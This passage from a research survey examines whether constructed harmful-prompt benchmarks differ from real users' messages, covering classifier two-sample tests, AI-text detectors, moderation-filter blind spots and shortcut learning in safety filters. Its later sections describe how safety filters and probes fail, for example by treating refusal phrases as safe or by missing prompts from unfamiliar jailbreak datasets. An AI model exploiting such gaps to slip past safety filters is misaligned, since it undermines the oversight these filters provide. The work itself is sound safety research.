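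A benchmark from 2023 might differ from this year's messages partly because users have changed. The distance between WildChat messages grew with the number of months between them, and in a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and more specific.

A useful study would report at least two baseline distances, one between random halves of the real messages and one between real messages from different months, places or websites. If a constructed set is further from real harmful messages than both baselines, and covers the same subjects, its wording is probably unusual. If its distance falls between the two baselines, the set may be no more unusual than messages from another group of users.

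The first baseline would be quite easy to add to Kaur's comparison, since the code is public and all three datasets are available to researchers. It would involve drawing random groups of 520 and 400 messages from the LMSYS sample and measuring their distances from each other and from the remaining messages. Those distances would show how much of the 0.014 to 0.022 is due to chance.

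## Can a simple classifier tell where a prompt came from?

A simple classifier can usually tell where a prompt came from. Such classifiers separate some constructed sets of harmful prompts from each other almost perfectly, and they can often separate simulated users from real ones. Nobody appears to have published the same test on real users' harmful prompts.

Cosine similarity treats all the numbers in an embedding alike. A source classifier learns which of those numbers differ between two sets of prompts, so it can find a difference that barely affects the average distance. Its score is also easier to interpret, since most people understand "right 80% of the time".

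### Running the test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the general procedure for the classifier two-sample test. A careful version for prompts has six steps:

1. Take equal numbers of prompts from each source, because accuracy is misleading when one source is much larger.
2. Keep near-copies together, so that they all end up in the training part or all in the test part.
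3. Turn each prompt into numbers, either with an embedding model or by counting features such as words, typos and line breaks.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training part.
5. Score the held-out prompts. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers repeat the process five times with a different fifth held out, so every prompt gets one score from a classifier that never trained on it.
6. Run the whole test again on two random halves of one source, which should give an AUC of about 0.5.

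The second step matters most for repetitive sets such as AdvBench. If a prompt has one near-copy and the researchers split the set at random into fifths, the classifier has about an 80% chance of training on the copy before it is tested on the prompt. It can then score well by matching near-identical sentences, without learning anything general about the source.

The sixth step, which splits one source into random halves, doesn't detect this problem. A prompt and its near-copy are about as likely to get different labels as the same label, so memorising one doesn't help the classifier label the other.

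Messages from the same person can cause a similar leak if they appear in both the training and test data. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained user simulators on WildChat and kept all of each user's conversations in the same split. A source classifier needs the same precaution.

### How much better than guessing?

A classifier that guesses has a 50% chance of getting each prompt right. With n balanced test prompts, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

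√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1 / (2√n)

For 200 test prompts, the standard deviation of a guessing classifier's accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% is 2.8 standard deviations above the 50% expected from guessing, and a guessing classifier would do that well only about three times in 1,000. So 60% is strong evidence that the two sources differ, even though the classifier gets four prompts in ten wrong.

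A small test can also miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting one:

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5, Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and z is 1.645 if researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 200 test prompts, the test would detect a true accuracy of 60% about 89% of the time, but 55% only about 41% of the time. Detecting a true accuracy of 55% in 80% of tests would take roughly 620 test prompts.

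These formulas account only for the random choice of test prompts. Retraining the classifier on different examples also changes its accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the test to roads for self-driving cars, treats this as a separate source of uncertainty and measures it by retraining several times.

A classifier can score high even when every difference between the sources is small. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that small differences in many dimensions can add up to a score that is surprisingly high but correct. Suppose two sources differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of an embedding's 384 numbers, and the numbers vary independently. The best possible classifier would be right 54% of the time using one number and 97.5% of the time using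 all of them. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but hundreds of differences too small to notice could still separate the sources almost perfectly.

A low score is harder to interpret. It could mean that the sources are alike, or that the classifier was too simple or had too little training data.

### One constructed set against another

Kumar and colleagues ran the test on harmful prompts to see how far their training data differed from their test benchmarks. The training prompts came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public AI safety dataset. The benchmarks were AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories of harm taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta.

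They embedded the prompts with one model, repeated the test with a second, and fitted a logistic regression on balanced samples with five-fold cross-validation.

| Training prompts compared with | AUC, first embedding model | AUC, second embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Other training prompts (same source) | 0.503 | 0.512 |

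Given one AdvBench prompt and one training prompt picked at random, the classifier would rank them in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. For HEx-PHI, the hardest benchmark to separate from the training prompts, the error rate was below 4%.

None of these sets contains messages from real users, so the results show how much constructed sets differ from each other. If a classifier separated WildChat's harmful messages from AdvBench with an AUC of 0.99, that alone wouldn't show that AdvBench was unrealistic, because a classifier can separate AdvBench from other constructed prompts just as well.

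AdvBench ranks first, which fits its stock phrases, but near-copies among its prompts may also have helped. The appendix that describes the test doesn't mention keeping near-copies in the same split, so that none appear in both the training and test data. The individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning, so we can't tell from the fitted weights whether the classifier relied on "step-by-step", sentence length or the subject of the request.

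Broad subject matter explains only part of the separation. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort all the prompts into 12 categories. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the combined benchmark prompts, while privacy violations made up 10.0% and 3.4%. Based on the gaps across all 12 categories, a classifier given only a prompt's category could be right at most about 62% of the time. But the categories are broad, so two sets could both have many "illegal activity" prompts and still cover quite different crimes.

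A direct test on real harmful prompts would be feasible. ToxicChat has roughly 720 toxic messages from real users. If researchers added 720 constructed prompts and held back a fifth of the total for testing, they would have 288 test prompts, and the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. By the formula above, a test of this size would detect a true accuracy of 60% about 96% of the time.

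### Real people and their imitators

Tests that include real people use harmless conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) used technical support chats between a telecommunications company's customers and human agents. They trained several small language models on about 88,000 of these chats and also prompted GPT-4o-mini to play a customer.

The two classifiers were a logistic regression based on counts of words and two- or three-word sequences, and mmBERT, a small language model trained to tell real from simulated text. For the single-message test, each simulator wrote a replacement for a real customer's message at the same point in a real conversation. The logistic regression received only the message being classified, while mmBERT also received the conversation up to that point. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

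| Simulated customer | One message, word counts | One message, mmBERT | Whole conversation, word counts | Whole conversation, mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, trained | 60.6% | 63.6% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained | 73.7% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 73.2% | 80.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 90.4% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that counted words worked nearly as well as the language model. The amount of text mattered much more than the choice between them. Single messages from the trained simulators were often hard to identify, but their whole conversations could be identified almost every time. Conversations in the real data averaged 20 turns.

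The simulators in that test also wrote the support agent's messages, so a classifier given whole conversations could have succeeded by spotting an unrealistic agent. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) kept only the users' messages from chatbot conversations. When they included the assistant's replies, their classifier could perfectly separate real from simulated conversations because the assistants had different styles.

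Veyret and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini translate everything into polite English, which should remove most slang, misspellings and rudeness, and retrained the word-count classifier. Accuracy fell by only about two points on average, and by about four for GPT-4o-mini's single messages. The simulators evidently differed from customers in more than spelling and politeness.

People found the best simulator much harder to spot than the classifiers did. Sixteen volunteers from the researchers' company chose the more realistic conversation in each pair. The researchers used the 333 votes to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Real conversations scored 1,111 and Qwen's scored 1,103, which is practically a tie, although both classifiers separated the two with over 97% accuracy. A source classifier can therefore detect a difference that readers would not notice and that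 may not affect a chatbot either.

A simulator whose messages are hard for the classifier to identify does not necessarily write better ones. Gemma's single messages were the hardest to identify, but the volunteers rated its conversations less realistic than Qwen's or Llama's, and the least coherent of all.

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, found a similar gap between classifiers and readers on Reddit. They had GPT-4 write replies in place of real users in 2016 discussions from two communities, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. They gave it the user's real comment history, no history, an invented history supporting the candidate, or an invented history opposing the candidate. The researchers read random samples and found it difficult to tell the real comments from the generated ones.

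A linear classifier, which works much like logistic regression, was trained on embeddings of the comments to sort them into five groups, one real and four generated. It was right about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused one generated group with another. In the Clinton community, every comment it labelled real was real, and it found 98.5% of the real comments. In the Trump community, 98.4% of the comments it labelled real were real, and it found 99.0% of the real comments.

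But each example was an average of one user's comments, about 14 per user in the Trump community and 52 in the Clinton one. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between comments and leaves what they share. Under simple assumptions, a classifier that was about 60% accurate on single comments would be about 83% accurate on averages of 14 and 97% accurate on averages of 52. The Reddit result is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier could identify one comment, let alone one harmful prompt.

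### Can it work from surface features alone?

A classifier that uses only countable features is easier to interpret than one based on embeddings, because each weight corresponds to a named feature. No one appears to have published such a classifier that distinguishes real harmful prompts from constructed ones, but there are results for other kinds of text.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 19 features of customers' behaviour. The classifier separated real customers from the default simulator in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an AUC of 0.998 on airline conversations. The most useful features included how often customers sent very short messages and how much their messages varied in length, neither of which can be measured in a single prompt.

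*SV-Detect* (2026) applies logistic regression to a fixed list of patterns that a program can search for, including curly quotation marks, bold text, words such as "moreover" and "kinda", and the length of the text. This classifier separated human from AI-generated text with AUCs of 0.76–0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88–0.91 on another. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% for a linear classifier based on stylistic features, but only 79% when the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written the AI text.

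Neither result is about prompts, and many of these features rarely appear in a one-sentence request. For example, "Write a fake doctor's note for Monday" has no bold text and no connecting words. Its only typographic clue is whether the apostrophe is curly or straight, which could depend on the writer's phone or on how someone cleaned the dataset.

The result also depends on which features the classifier uses. Cirulli and colleagues found no substantial differences between real and generated Reddit comments in sentence length, articles, function words or vocabulary, although embeddings separated them easily. But length alone can often distinguish WildJailbreak from HarmBench, so any test of surface features should report a separate length-only score.

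### General AI-text detectors struggle with short prompts

General detectors of AI-written text may not suit this task, because most developers tune them on passages of several hundred tokens and HarmBench's median request has 17. Their advantage is that they need no examples from the two sources being compared.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors on passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and on text from two open models. The best was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. The middle column shows how much AI text it caught when the researchers set a separate threshold for each length, so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human texts. The last column shows how many human texts it wrongly flagged when they set one threshold on 200-token passages and used it at every length.

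| Length in tokens | AI text detected | Human text flagged, with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The false alarms arise because these detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and averages of a few tokens vary more. If the typical score for human text stays the same at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ gives this false-alarm rate at length n:

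false alarms = 1 − Φ(z√(n / n₀))

With a 5% target at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, fairly close to the 29.4% that Janga and Zhan measured. The direction of the error depends on the detector. A simpler detector, based on how predictable each word is to GPT-2, flagged only 1.0% of human texts at 10 tokens with its 200-token threshold, because short human passages scored lower on average. It also caught very little AI text at that length.

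*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports better results for Binoculars, which stayed stable at every text length tested. Two other detectors did badly on 50-word texts, with Fast-DetectGPT catching 32% of AI text, down from 72%, and RADAR flagging 61% of human texts as AI.

A classifier can work on short text if it trains on the right material. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), detectors trained separately for each length on academic writing had AUCs of 0.82–0.88 with 25 to 50 characters and above 0.92 with 125. A classifier might learn to recognize constructed prompts from a single benchmark just as easily, but it may not work on prompts from other sources.

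Two studies ran the commercial detector Pangram on users' messages to chatbots. Naous and colleagues used opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens and averaged Pangram's estimates of how likely each was to have been written by a person. Gul and colleagues joined each user's messages until the combined text passed 100 words, where the conversation was long enough, and reported the share of text that Pangram classed as human.

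| Who wrote the messages | Naous and colleagues | Gul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 90% human | 85% human |
| General models prompted to act as users | 0–3% | 0.4–8% |
| Models trained on users' messages from chat logs | 78–80% | 32–59% |

Pangram easily detected text from general models, which produce most model-written harmful prompts. However, both studies gave it more text than a typical user message contains, and models trained to write like users were much harder to detect. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored 80% in the first study and 40% in the second, so the result depends heavily on the detector version and the choice of text.

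Gul and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each simulator. The one for UserLM-8B gave that simulator's conversations an average 13% probability of being real, while the classifiers gave real conversations an average of 96%. Training on the exact source helps. Pangram may also have been right about some of the real text it classed as AI-written, since users sometimes paste a chatbot's earlier answer into a message.

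### Labelling a single message

Detecting that two datasets differ is much easier than identifying the source of one message. A company might want to identify the source of each message so it can remove automated tests from its logs before studying what customers ask for.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are model-written. A classifier catches 95% of those and correctly passes 95% of the messages that people wrote.

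| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Written by people | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The classifier flags 590 messages in the log, but only 95 of them, about 16%, are model-written. On a balanced test set, 95% of the flagged messages would be model-written. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but the log has 99 human messages for every model-written one, so most of the flags are false alarms.

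The scores in Kumar and colleagues' test look less impressive when model-written messages are rare. An AUC of 0.964 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, assuming the classifier's scores for each source follow bell curves of equal width. If 1% of traffic were model-written, only about 8% of the messages it flagged would be model-written. For Binoculars at 50 tokens, with its 5% false-alarm rate, the figure would be about 4%.

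Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few model-written messages. If the classifier in the table caught every model-written message, the share of flagged messages that were model-written would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of human messages, the share would rise to about 91%.

The same classifier can still estimate how much of the log is model-written, without labelling any particular message correctly:

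share = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%. The estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the classifier flagged 6% of human messages but the company assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 2.1%, more than double the true share.

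## Is the difference style, topic or the way the data were collected?

The difference is probably due to all three, but nobody appears to have separated them for harmful prompts. A source classifier uses anything that distinguishes its two sets of prompts, so it can be right almost every time even if the people who wrote them have similar styles. Subject, website, date, language and data cleaning can all reveal a prompt's source, as can the filter researchers use to find harmful messages in a log.

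### Collection alone can leave a mark

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which of three large collections of web text a passage came from. The collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, are used to train language models. All three come from the same public archive of the web, and their makers removed duplicates and poor-quality text in similar ways. The model was still right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

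The model correctly identified whether a passage came from C4 or FineWeb about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Mansour and Heckel then altered the passages in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, format kept | 83.2% |
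| Reworded more freely | 79.5% |
| Reworded, with line breaks and lists discouraged | 66.0% |
| Original wording, line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's rewording should have replaced much of the original phrasing, but accuracy fell by only four to eight points until the instructions also discouraged line breaks and lists. Broad subject matter explains little, because the two datasets had similar shares of 13 general themes. Some of the formatting comes from software rather than writers. In another of the datasets, the text-extraction program often put line breaks between sentences.

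These passages averaged hundreds of tokens, so a one-sentence request would offer fewer clues. But if one team deletes line breaks from its prompts and another keeps them, a classifier can tell the two sets apart without learning anything about who wrote them.

### Harm categories, websites and languages

Subject matter could separate real harmful messages from benchmark prompts almost by itself. About 88.5% of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual, compared with 3.9% of the benchmark prompts that Kumar and colleagues sorted by category. Given equal numbers of each, a program that ignored style and checked only whether a prompt was sexual would identify the source correctly about 92% of the time (the average of 88.5% and 96.1%). This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different tools with different definitions.

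The mix of subjects also differs between logs. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of flagged conversations had sexual content and 39% had harassment, according to the counts that Zheng and colleagues published. (A conversation can fall into both categories.)

Different websites attract different people. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool on several collections, and it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where users chose which chats to share. They suggest that WildChat's anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Links to WildChat's chatbot circulated on several Reddit forums, so those communities may be overrepresented. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs.

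A classifier could also tell sources apart by when their prompts were written. The expanded WildChat covers more than two years and several generations of OpenAI models, while a team may write a whole benchmark in a few weeks. The classifier could learn to recognise references to recent news or to a particular model, which are weak evidence of how people phrase requests.

Language is the easiest of these differences to remove. Only 53% of WildChat's turns are in English, so most researchers would drop the rest before comparing the log with an English benchmark. But Zhao and colleagues found that users commonly switch between languages. A strict language filter may discard messages that mix languages, even though this mixing is a real habit that constructed prompts seldom reproduce.

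### Cleaning removes some of the evidence

Before labelling ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues dropped prompts of fewer than three words, non-English prompts and content such as non-ASCII characters. ASCII is a basic set of letters, digits and symbols that excludes emojis, accented letters and curly quotation marks. Someone studying the cleaned data might therefore conclude that people who send toxic messages hardly ever use emojis. Lin and colleagues also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses with placeholders, which constructed prompts rarely need.

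*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of chatbots' behaviour, removed very short WildChat prompts because they tend to produce generic replies, and very long ones to save money. These choices suit the study but make the remaining prompts less useful for comparing styles. The same is true of the length limits that Zheng and colleagues set before mapping topics.

### What a moderation filter leaves out

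Harmful messages are so rare that researchers usually use a program to find them. ToxicChat is the best-documented case of what such a program can miss, because people also labelled many of the messages.

Lin and colleagues sampled opening messages sent to the Vicuna chatbot between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four researchers first labelled 720 of them as a trial and agreed on 96% of the labels. To save work on the rest, they used Perspective, a toxicity detector, and treated any message it scored below about 0.04 out of 1 as harmless. The trial suggested that this shortcut would miss one in 48 toxic messages. People labelled the remaining messages. The finished dataset has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic.

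The team then tested four existing detectors on the part of the test data that people had labelled.

| Detector | Flagged messages that were toxic | Toxic messages caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |

OpenAI's tool was usually right when it flagged a message, but it missed 88% of the toxic ones. At those rates, a log of 10,000 messages would contain 710 toxic ones, and the tool would flag about 99, 83 of them toxic. A researcher who checked only the flagged messages by hand would find few mistakes and could easily overlook the 627 toxic messages the tool missed.

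The messages a tool like this finds are probably the most explicit ones. Zheng and colleagues read conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and concluded that OpenAI's tool was accurate on highly toxic content but missed many other harmful messages, including a racist request written as a few lines of computer code. A "real harmful" set chosen this way would make users look blunter than they are. A classifier that separated this set from politely worded constructed prompts would partly be detecting how the tool selected the messages.

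The table is weaker evidence on this point than it may seem. OpenAI's tool caught jailbreaks almost as often as toxic messages in general, so that kind of disguise had little effect on its detection rate. But Perspective and ToxDectRoberta caught jailbreaks much less often than other toxic messages.

Two researchers who filter the same log with different tools could describe quite different groups of harmful messages. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages, but Detoxify and OpenAI's tool agreed on only 3.73%, just over a third of the messages that at least one tool flagged. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

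Human labels can also miss harmful messages. ToxicChat's definition of toxicity centres on offensive, sexist and hateful content, so it probably leaves out most polite requests for help with fraud.

### Newer datasets still rely on filters

For the WildGuard training data, Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to label 944 real-user prompts as harmful and 944 as benign. They had people check 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled, but did not consider this necessary for the real-user prompts. If the tool missed as much as it did in ToxicChat, about 6% of the prompts labelled benign, or roughly 60, would be toxic. The actual number could be quite different, because the tool has changed over time and the prompts came from other logs.

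The dataset's model-written jailbreaks use tactics taken from user messages that the same tool selected, so a tactic that reliably kept messages from being flagged was less likely to be collected.

Filters also affect research on the expanded WildChat. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used the open version, which leaves out the flagged conversations. Anyone who searched that version for harmful requests would find only those the filters had missed, probably including many mild or well-disguised ones. A researcher who used the flagged conversations would have the opposite problem, so the two could draw opposite conclusions from the same log about how openly people ask for harmful things.

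Language models may be better at this job than older moderation tools. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on 200 chatbot replies. The model flagged 99 of the 112 replies they considered unsafe and wrongly flagged one other. But the test used replies rather than prompts. GPT-4o-mini had also already flagged half of the sample, so it would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe replies in ordinary traffic.

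The most reliable method is to have people read a random sample of unfiltered messages. At ToxicChat's rate, they would need to read about 14,000 messages to find 1,000 toxic ones.

### Who wrote the "real" prompts?

A message in a log may not be the sender's own writing. The thousands of copied jailbreaks in WildChat reflect the style of the few people who wrote them, some of whom may have had help from a chatbot. Users also paste text from other chatbots or ask one model to write a prompt for another. This may account for some of the real users' text that Pangram classed as AI-written.

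Some of the text in chat logs also comes from scripts rather than from people typing. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 conversations into 20 topics and found that two topics contained many prompts built from the same template, which they suspect were submitted in batches. They also warn that the log may include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models. Prompts from safety benchmarks could have entered the same way, in which case constructed prompts would be labeled "real".

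WildChat also contains large sets of near-identical automated prompts. *Would this change your answer?* groups prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. This simple method works well for templates with a fixed opening, but it misses those whose opening varies.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed templated conversations from the later part of the expanded WildChat. The unusual spikes in traffic shrank by more than half, but the numbers of users and conversations remained abnormally high. The paper notes that its definition of a template was narrow and probably missed other automated use.

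*Would this change your answer?* uses "WildChat" as shorthand for a mixture in which 8.7% of the prompts come from three other datasets. The paper explains this clearly, but the name could still mislead someone who reuses the prompts.

Mislabelled prompts can make real and constructed sets look either more or less alike. Suppose that a classifier perfectly separates human from model-written text, but a share m of the "real" prompts came from the same model as the constructed ones. The classifier can only guess when it compares those prompts with the constructed set, so its AUC would be

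(1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2

If 10% of the real prompts were mislabelled, the AUC would fall to 0.95. Scripted templates raise the AUC, because a classifier can easily learn to recognise thousands of messages with the same opening.

### Matched pairs from WildChat

Comparing matched pairs avoids many of these problems because both messages belong to the same conversation. The largest such comparison of chatbot messages described here comes from Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They took 1,000 English WildChat conversations, hid the user's last message in each, and had GPT-5 predict it from everything before it. Two attempts failed, leaving 998 pairs.

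GPT-5 Mini then scored each message from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and "information pacing". Pacing scores are high for messages that state only the immediate need and low for messages that give all the details at once. Real messages averaged 4.07 across the three scales, and predicted messages averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, lower in 11.8% and the same in 24.9%.

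This is good evidence of a difference in style, but the two kinds of message still overlap considerably. Someone who used the score to pick the real message from each pair, and guessed when there was a tie, would be right about 76% of the time.

The two messages in each pair also match more closely in context than in content. After a chatbot has drafted a birthday message, for example, the user might type "shorter", while the model predicts "Could you add a joke about his love of golf?" These differ in what they ask for as well as how they ask. The largest gap between real and predicted messages was in information pacing, at 1.56 points compared with about 0.9 for each of the other two scales, and how much detail a message gives depends partly on what the person wants.

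The scoring also assumes that short, casual messages are typical of users, so a real person who writes formal paragraphs gets a low score. Jeong and colleagues checked the scores against ratings by 30 people and found a strong overall correlation of 0.80, but only 0.44 for informality. That check covered model-written requests, not the WildChat pairs.

The only matched pairs of harmful text here are posts from the forum 4chan. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* had uncensored models rewrite 200 posts that OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled harmful. The tool also labelled 184 of the rewrites harmful, and the study found no significant differences between these and the originals in its tests. The tests were meant to check whether synthetic text was suitable for the study's experiments, not whether a classifier could recognise it.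 Forum posts are also written to other people rather than to a model, and keeping only the pairs in which both versions were labelled harmful may have removed the rewrites that changed most.

### Controls that isolate style

Four controls would help separate style from the other explanations. Researchers have used versions of all of them, but mostly on harmless text or for other purposes.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Studies that used a version of it |
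|---|---|---|
| Match topic and length | Different subjects, or one set simply being longer | Mehri and colleagues (topic); Steigerwald and colleagues (length) |
| Mask content words | Vocabulary that reveals the subject | Mehri and colleagues |
| Hold out whole sources | Quirks of a single dataset | Fomin; Lin and colleagues |
| Test on matched pairs | Different goals, users or contexts | Veyret and colleagues; Jeong and colleagues |

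A comparison needs to match prompts on length and on subjects narrower than a broad category such as "fraud". Jeong and colleagues did not match length in their 998 pairs and adjusted for it only in a separate analysis of 100 model-written requests.

**Masking** replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels. "Write a fake doctor's note for Monday" becomes "VERB a ADJECTIVE NOUN's NOUN for NOUN", which keeps the sentence pattern and hides the topic. It also hides slang and misspellings, so it can't test those parts of style. Mehri and colleagues used a looser version when they had a model describe users' behaviour without task-specific words.

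Rewording a text keeps its content but removes much of its style. Mansour and Heckel found that classifiers remained accurate on reworded text, as did Veyret and colleagues, so the original phrasing was not the only clue. Style in a broader sense could still be a clue, since rewording may preserve how much a person explains and in what order.

**Holding out whole sources** means testing a classifier on datasets it never saw in training. Lin and colleagues did this with toxicity detectors. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages caught. A detector trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1 on ToxicChat's test data, while the best of six detectors trained on other datasets scored 51.6. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of toxicity. Fomin also held out datasets to test harm detectors. To test a classifier that separates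 real from constructed prompts, researchers could train it on LMSYS-Chat-1M (real) and AdvBench (constructed), then test it on WildChat (real) and SORRY-Bench (constructed). If it still separated the two, it would have learned something more general than the quirks of one benchmark.

The most direct test would be to pair real users' harmful messages with model-written versions of the same requests. ToxicChat is a reasonable place to start because it has human labels. About 180 of its roughly 720 toxic messages are jailbreaks, which users may have copied. Excluding them would leave about 540 messages to pair.

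## Do the differences change how models and safety filters behave?

The differences can change how models and safety filters behave, but most of the evidence comes from constructed prompts, and much of it from small classifiers rather than chatbots. In some experiments, a new sentence pattern reverses a classifier's output, while in others a complete rewrite makes almost no difference.

### How a source becomes a shortcut

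A safety filter is a classifier that checks messages to or from a chatbot. In training, it learns to use anything that predicts the label "harmful", and a prompt's source can predict it very well. Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 harmful prompts, 970 of them constructed and 30 from real users, which is roughly the mix in WildGuard's training data. It also trains on 1,000 harmless messages, all from real users. A rule that flags every prompt that looks constructed would be right 98.5% of the time on this data, but it would miss every harmful message in a chatbot's real traffic because it doesn't take harm into account.

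Constructed harmless prompts make this rule much less useful. If half of the harmless messages were constructed too, its accuracy would fall to 73.5%. WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes help in this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones on the same topic, which keep the alarming vocabulary where possible. The source pool has 155,769 of these harmless prompts. The paper argues that the filter can then learn only from intent. That is probably too optimistic, since a model that generates thousands of legitimate purposes may use stock phrases for them too.

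Shortcuts can appear even when one model writes both kinds of example. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to generate high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The model's first attempts relied too heavily on specific words to signal the difference, so the researchers had it generate a variety of situations first.

Filters that check chatbots' replies can take a well-documented shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and found that all 10,651 refusals were labelled "unharmful", so a filter could learn that refusal phrases make a reply safe, whatever else it contains. On the paper's measure of this weakness, one filter scored 37.7%, compared with 0.7% in a control test. The gap was at least 10.3 points for every filter trained on the two datasets examined, but at most 1.4 points for filters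 based on Aegis2, which has a wider variety of safe replies. This pattern is what a shortcut would produce, though the filters may differ in other ways too.

### Testing a filter on an unfamiliar dataset

A filter that relies on recognizing a prompt's source should do worse on a dataset it has never seen. Fomin tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email.

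The detectors were *probes*, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a text). Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. He then held out one whole dataset at a time, treating two very similar datasets as one, for a total of 17 rounds.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, same datasets | AUC, whole dataset held out |
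|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from about one in 250 to one in 11. Results varied widely by dataset. When each dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. A quarter of those HarmBench prompts concern copyright, which may partly explain the low score, since a request for song lyrics can look ordinary.

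Training the probe on AdvBench also helped it recognize HarmBench prompts, and vice versa. When Fomin held out both benchmarks at once, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A filter that does well on an unfamiliar benchmark may therefore have been trained on a similar one.

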